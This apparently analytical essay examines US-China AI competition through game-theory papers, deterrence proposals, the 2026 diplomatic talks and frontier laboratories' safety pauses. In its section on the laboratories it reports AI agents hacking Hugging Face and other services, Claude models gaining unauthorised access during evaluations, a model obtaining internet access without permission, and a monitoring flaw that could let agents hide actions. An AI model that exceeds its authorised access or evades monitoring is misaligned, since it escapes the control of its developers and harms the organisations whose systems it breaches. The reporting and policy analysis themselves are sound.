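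Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's more persuasive argument is that one country's choice affects the other's. If the United States raced, Chinese leaders would be convinced that they had to race too. If it held back, it could still use threats or agreements to discourage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but many advocates believe the United States is in exactly this situation.

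### Two games with opposite answers

Two papers use game theory to study whether fear of catastrophe would make self-interested states stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that it can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that the severity of the catastrophe makes no difference.

In Roussel and colleagues' game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI is perfectly safe if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 in the harshest version of the game. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, where C can be much larger than 1.

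Suppose the states are equally advanced and luck plays only a small part. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82 percent. A state whose rival pauses expects 0.5 from pausing and

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

from racing. Pausing is better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9, because the state that pauses will probably lose and will suffer any catastrophe the winner causes. Between these values the two states could settle into either a mutual pause or a mutual race, depending on what each expects of the other.

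The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C in four situations.

| Situation | Mutual pause becomes stable | Mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, little luck, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but a safe loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but one state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice | 3.6 | 3.6 |

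The last row bears directly on the value of an American lead. A lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach when C is fairly low, because the laggard needs a stronger reason to give up its best chance of winning. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the risk of catastrophe is just under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. Once C is above 3.6, both states pause without having to trust each other, because the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

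Roussel and colleagues misleadingly call the pause a moratorium. In their formulas one state always wins, even if both pause, so the game compares fast, risky development with slow, safe development. It does not show that states would accept an indefinite ban on superintelligence. Another limitation is that the 15 percent risk is a judgement based on surveys of researchers.

In practice, the effect of C depends on how large governments believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, on the day he returned to office.

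Tan begins with two states that are ready to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the prize is worth 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is not, both states lose 100. A state that deploys first expects

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13.

The state deploys anyway, because if it waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous AI and the state expects −20 instead of −13. If the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the state would expect −193 from deploying and −200 from waiting, so deploying would still be better by 7. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because both states face the same catastrophe whichever one deploys.

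In this example, a state facing a catastrophe of 100 would deploy for any prize above 1.25, even though deployment is worth the total expected harm only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not attack can expect peace to continue, so a larger potential disaster gives it a stronger reason to wait.

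The games differ mainly in what happens if a state waits. In Roussel and colleagues' game, both states can choose safer development, which removes the danger. In Tan's game, if one state waits, its rival takes the same risk anyway. If waiting meant that neither state deployed, it would be worth 0, and no state would choose the alternative, which is worth −13. Tan makes a similar point about a RAND Corporation model in which states can end up cooperating when misalignment would be very harmful. That model describes states deciding whether to race, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way.

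A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an additional reason to hurry. In the same example, suppose it believes that its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. By its own estimate, deploying first reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by 10, so it would accept the cost of 1 even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Each state can believe that it is the more careful one, and an American government convinced that its safety standards are better might hurry for this reason without noticing that the Chinese government was reasoning the same way.

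Tan suggests making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm, or sharing the prize with the loser. Liability would be difficult to enforce against a superpower, and impossible if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, the loser would need to receive about 49 percent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both proposed sharing the benefits of AI, but neither proposed sharing power so equally.

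Tan's game is more alarming, but it applies only if each government is right to assume that the other will deploy. Rendall and colleagues see little evidence that China has committed itself to a race for superintelligence. If they are right, the two governments still have a chance to choose safer development together, and an American sprint for a decisive lead could end that chance.

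## Limits between the United States and China: threats, restraint and the talks of 2026

To choose safer AI development together, the United States and China each need some assurance that the other will keep an agreement that no court can enforce. Two American proposals would provide that assurance in opposite ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each country to threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, wants each to promise not to attack, and to prepare for the harm that AI might cause anyway. The two governments' talks in 2026 have produced much less than either proposal requires.

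### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The paper argues that no great power could tolerate a rival's superintelligence, because losing control of it would endanger everyone and a rival that kept control could dominate everyone else. A state that saw such a project coming would therefore try to disable it, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start one.

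The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out how far the project had got. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt its data or quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the attacker could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it. The next step would be to bomb the data centre, and the last would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the earlier steps to work, which would make bombing unnecessary.

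For the threat to deter anyone, each government has to see what the other is building and distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that serves customers. Under the proposal, governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would not accept and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. Eventually they might admit inspectors, perhaps AI systems that would protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

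*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because it would have no means of enforcement. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Sabotage is meant to provide the penalty that a moratorium lacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count sabotage as racing, even though it is hostile, because it would slow both countries down.

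They worry that if AI projects become hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. Sabotage could become harder even if nobody intended it, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, and better protection against thieves would also protect a laboratory from sabotage by a foreign government.

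Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would be credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious time to attack, and a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to do so.

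A simple calculation shows why the lack of a clear threshold matters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and an intelligence service detects 90 percent of real cases but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. An alarm would then have only about a 16 percent chance of being correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack by mistake. If the initial chance were 50 percent, 90 percent of alarms would be correct. The policy is therefore most dangerous while superintelligence is unlikely, unless governments are patient enough to ignore most alarms.

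Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever strategists recommend, so they should agree on measures that make the temptation less dangerous. An advocate can also answer the point about hundreds of targets by arguing that a saboteur does not have to destroy a country's whole AI industry if spoiling the largest training run would delay it by several months.

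The second answer has some merit, but secret sabotage is a poor deterrent. A company that thinks its training run failed because of a software bug will fix the bug and try again. To deter the company's government, the attacker has to reveal what it did, and the victim may then retaliate. Under either answer, a government still has no way to recognise when to act.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr bases his alternative on a different forecast, that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. If so, neither country would reach a single moment when it could conquer the other. The greater danger would be a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen, criminals attacking a power grid, or an AI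 system causing damage that nobody ordered. Attacking another country's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others. American intelligence services would watch foreign AI progress more closely and learn to trace the source of an attack. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting its data centres, improving cybersecurity, preparing essential services to keep running during disruptions, and supporting research on controlling AI. A rival could then no longer expect to escape retaliation for an attack.

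Parts of this plan work against each other. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions, but he also suggests hiding some of its AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for China to check what the United States was doing. Chinese officials could also see the continued investment as preparation for a decisive lead. And because the plan puts no limit on capabilities, both countries could follow it fully and still build systems that neither could control.

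The most serious objection is that the forecast might be wrong. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could make one or both governments fear strategic defeat. An intelligence explosion might be such a threshold. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Mazarr replies that an attack would still be impractical and extremely risky, and that resilience, better intelligence and a habit of reassurance would lessen the shock somewhat. They probably would, but a government that feared permanent defeat might accept the risks of attacking.

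The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Two countries that adopted MAIM will have spent years ready to attack each other over a danger that never arrived if progress is gradual, while two that adopted Mazarr's plan may have no prepared way to stop a rival's project if progress is sudden. Better intelligence and clear communication would be useful in either case, so governments could start with those and delay the threats until there was stronger evidence of a sudden jump.

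### Whether China is racing

China's aims matter for both plans. Promises of restraint may not stop its government if it is determined to reach superintelligence first. If it is not, American threats of sabotage could persuade it to try.

Chinese policy mostly emphasises using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. This fits the reports Mazarr summarises, in which Chinese experts expect competition to be gradual. They think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and that openly available models will win China influence abroad.

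Some Chinese companies have ambitions beyond adoption. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. A company's goal is not a government programme, but this is also true of American companies, and the United States is still generally seen as being in the race. The Chinese government's policy of adoption shows only what it wants officials and businesses to do, and does not rule out a secret project.

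The evidence on chips is ambiguous. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, that Chinese customers were ordering few of them, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He had an interest in saying that American controls were working. Neglecting the best chips on offer would be unwise for a government that expected the race to be over in two years, but a government preparing for a long race, and afraid that Washington might cut off supplies at any time, could sensibly build up its own industry first.

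Chinese models show that the country is a serious competitor, but they are weak evidence of its goal, because a company would try to match the best American models whether it wanted to sell useful products or build superintelligence. In September, Trump claimed that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps by two, while Drexel reports a lead of a few months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

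Both sides of the American debate often claim more than this evidence supports. Chinese companies are competing hard, and their government wants widespread adoption and independence from American suppliers. There is little public sign of a national crash programme for superintelligence, although a government could hide one for a while or start one later.

### A country that thinks it is already slowed

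From China's point of view, the United States has already limited China's pace. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. It also restricted the use of chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

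Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators predicted such restrictions and argued they would only push Chinese firms to become more self-sufficient. They also thought Trump wanted to talk about AI because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. In July, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South.

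An equal limit on the pace of AI development would therefore seem unequal to the Chinese government. If both countries agreed to increase their computing power by no more than half each year, the United States would keep its advantage, and China would have accepted a second limit on top of the export controls. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips in return, but American negotiators would see those chips as the source of the lead they wanted to protect. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to fall further behind without a treaty, but a Chinese government that expects to catch up has less reason to accept such terms.

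### What the two governments have agreed

The commitments so far differ in how firmly the two governments have recorded them. None limits how fast either country may develop AI.

| Date | Commitment | Record | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting | On means |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Statements by both governments | None |
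| September 2026 | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Statements by both governments | None |
| September 2026 | A future memorandum on communication between the two militaries in a crisis | Statement by China's foreign ministry | None |
| November 2026 | People will take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account in an interview | On means |

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by promising this. The promise also left them free to use AI in the systems that would warn a president of an attack, and it included no way to check compliance. Its main value was to show that the two governments could agree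 on a limit to military AI.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments, but the sociologist Junmin Wang, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called it almost fruitless on science and technology.

The September summit in Washington produced the first written arrangements. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments but calls the technology AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry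 said only that it respected the American wording.

The difference in names could cause practical trouble if the Americans used "SI" to mean only the most powerful systems, but so far the Trump administration has used it for AI in general. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders, but because both men also run the trade talks, it could be easy to suspend in a quarrel over tariffs.

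### The incident channel

The channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. Chinese officials can trace the attack to the United States but can't tell whether the government ordered it. A quick message that explained the accident and offered technical help might prevent retaliation. Such an accident is plausible, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

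Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that when the two governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

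A low threshold would give each government more warning but reveal more about its companies' work, while a high one might delay a message until after the damage. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their governments. Both governments would also need technical staff to handle the messages. The details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

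Such a channel fits Mazarr's plan better than it fits MAIM, because it deals with separate accidents and offers reassurance. It would also make MAIM less dangerous, because a government could ask about an alarming project before attacking it. But Mazarr would begin with each country promising to leave the other's AI programme alone, and neither has done so.

Trump also told reporters on 26 September that, despite the talks, the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to share its work. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

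### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. He had earlier suggested the talks might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

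Shared testing methods could make AI safer without slowing either country. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to tell when a model was hiding its abilities, American laboratories could use it immediately. Some tests could still be awkward to share, because a test for whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a network also reveals what the people who wrote it know about doing so.

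Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is much more general. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to it in those terms.

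Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that could have very different effects. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave machines to choose thousands of targets during the day, whereas the first would require someone to take part in each of those choices.

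Even the stricter version might not achieve much in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserved certain decisions for people. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target may not control the decision, despite taking part in it. The American armed forces are also expanding their use of autonomous weapons. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills intended to preserve human responsibility in warfare have not passed.

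Trump's remarks on regulating AI were mixed. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. After the summit, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later spoke of "joint guardrails". These statements are compatible if he rejects an international regulator but would accept rules that each country enforced at home. China would prefer a central role for the United Nations. Trump also ruled out regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which would probably exclude any speed limit strict enough to matter.

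### Whether China would keep to a limit

Many Americans who want a lead expect China to evade any limit it accepts. They can point to two assurances Xi gave in Washington in September 2015. He said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but within three years it had put missiles there. He also agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

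Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also understand that a few months' advantage could be decisive. Each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. This objection applies to the United States as much as to China and does not depend on China's record. It is a good argument against a treaty that bans superintelligence without a way to detect violations early.

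It is a much weaker argument against the commitments of 2026. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than before the channel existed. If China let machines make military decisions, it would gain speed but run the same risk of accidental war that led its leaders to discuss a limit. Chinese officials also have reasons for distrust. Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

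McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought talking could build some confidence and help each government understand the dangers. The incident channel could also provide evidence of how reliable each government is. If an agent from one country breaks into a computer system in the other, the victims may be able to trace it themselves and check whether the first country's government reported it.

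## The AI laboratories in 2026: pauses, releases and calls to slow down

Companies can slow down without an agreement between the United States and China. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Both companies also kept releasing stronger models, so the year's events are evidence both for and against the fear that competition makes laboratories careless.

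### Anthropic's changed promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for the new condition is that a company that stops while level with its rivals may let somebody less careful go first. But if every laboratory adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. The promise is therefore weakest when the leaders are nearly level, which is also when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

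In June Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". But the post also records that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The company therefore used some of its lead for caution, as advocates of a lead say a careful company would.

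### What made the laboratories stop

The most serious incident of the year was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission.

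The table lists the main pauses in training and testing from July on. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Company and dates | Trigger | What stopped | Rival release around that time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, for two weeks; the largest planned training run, until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
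| Anthropic, summer | Claude's intrusions during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model's internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | OpenAI resumed both, with internet access blocked |
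| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Anthropic may extend the delay |

None of these pauses stopped all work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued at OpenAI in August. Still, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency" about better safeguards at a press briefing on the company's new safety measures. He felt this urgency partly because he expected similar AI development elsewhere.

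The companies also held back finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days, but the public did not learn this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company set teams of agents to attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found. The day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds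 of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Three of the four pauses in the table began after a company's models had done something the company had tried to prevent. Competition did not stop the companies from reacting to these incidents, but with a more capable system, reacting afterwards may be too late. Anthropic's November delay is the exception, which makes it the best evidence that a laboratory in a close race will sometimes slow down before an incident occurs.

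### Whether pausing cost a company its place

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still among the leading developers at the end of the year, but this is limited evidence that a developer can pause without falling behind. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest training run, too soon for that run to have produced it, so any setback from the August pause would appear in a later model. Similarly, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, so it must have done nearly all the work before the pause.

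The pauses were also short compared with the gap between competitors. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. Six weeks is almost half, which supports Amodei's description of Anthropic's delay as "very substantial".

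Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time. It also released two new products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them in a ranking of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But the delayed Claude model would not have been ready by then even without the delay, so nobody can yet tell whether the delay will make Anthropic lose its place.

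Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. However, the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, though its exact length is harder to confirm.

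Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise does not show that investors approved, because index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the news. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

The public record also overrepresents cautious decisions, because companies announce their pauses but have little reason to disclose the warnings they overrule. Nobody can calculate how much competition affected the companies' decisions without knowing both how often they overruled warnings and what they would have done without rivals.

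### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Some employees called for pacing before their chief executives did. A public statement by staff of frontier AI companies had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, according to a copy of the list of signatories posted by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Of those, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they worried about their careers. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

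Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a group of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might hijack computers across the whole internet.

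Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His view partly answers the objection that safety research needs more powerful models. If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study and mainly lack time.

His plan has three steps:

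1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, since competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.
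3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei still wants the democracies to stay ahead, because he wants to use their lead for safety. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports these measures against China: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. His position has therefore changed less since 2024 than the essay's title suggests.

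The two aims conflict if the slowdown is long. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States took two years longer and China continued at its present pace, China would reach those levels first. The plan can work only if China also slows down or controls are strict enough to make the American lead much longer.

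The New Indian Express compares the plan to the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. It notes that this outcome ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The criticism is fair because the essay discusses chips at much greater length than shared information about incidents. But in the game this outcome is still safer than a race between both states, so a slowdown by the leader could do some good even if China refused to join.

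In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions why Amodei is so sure that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A small advantage in models does not automatically produce more factories, energy or soldiers. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not explained how large a lead the United States needs or how China would respond.

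### The replies

Amodei's main competitors were surprisingly supportive. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse.

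These statements committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and none of the executives promised a particular speed of development. Still, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing moderate danger might either race or pace. If the laboratories are in that position, public support for pacing could help even before anyone signs an agreement.

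President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said "whoever wins AI, wins". If the government believes this, it is unlikely to help companies agree on a limit, and the second step of Amodei's plan depends on that help.

China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This was predictable, since the essay containing the proposal asked Washington to tighten its chip controls. The two governments nonetheless agreed to a dialogue on AI later that month.

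### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics suspect that Amodei's proposal serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulation would let laboratories with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the rules.

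Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. Making every company pay for the same audits or licensing would help the leaders, because small companies would bear a larger burden relative to their income. An agreement that slowed all companies by the same proportion would tend to preserve their order. A limit that applied only to models more capable than any before would help followers, who could keep advancing while the leader waited.

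Anthropic also has strong financial reasons to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August, many lasting years. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These commitments require a great deal of revenue, which a slowdown that also bound its competitors would protect better than pausing alone. Self-interest and concern for safety therefore both favour a common rule. Even if Congress knew Amodei's motives, it would still have to work out whether the rule was a good one.

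### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

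1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

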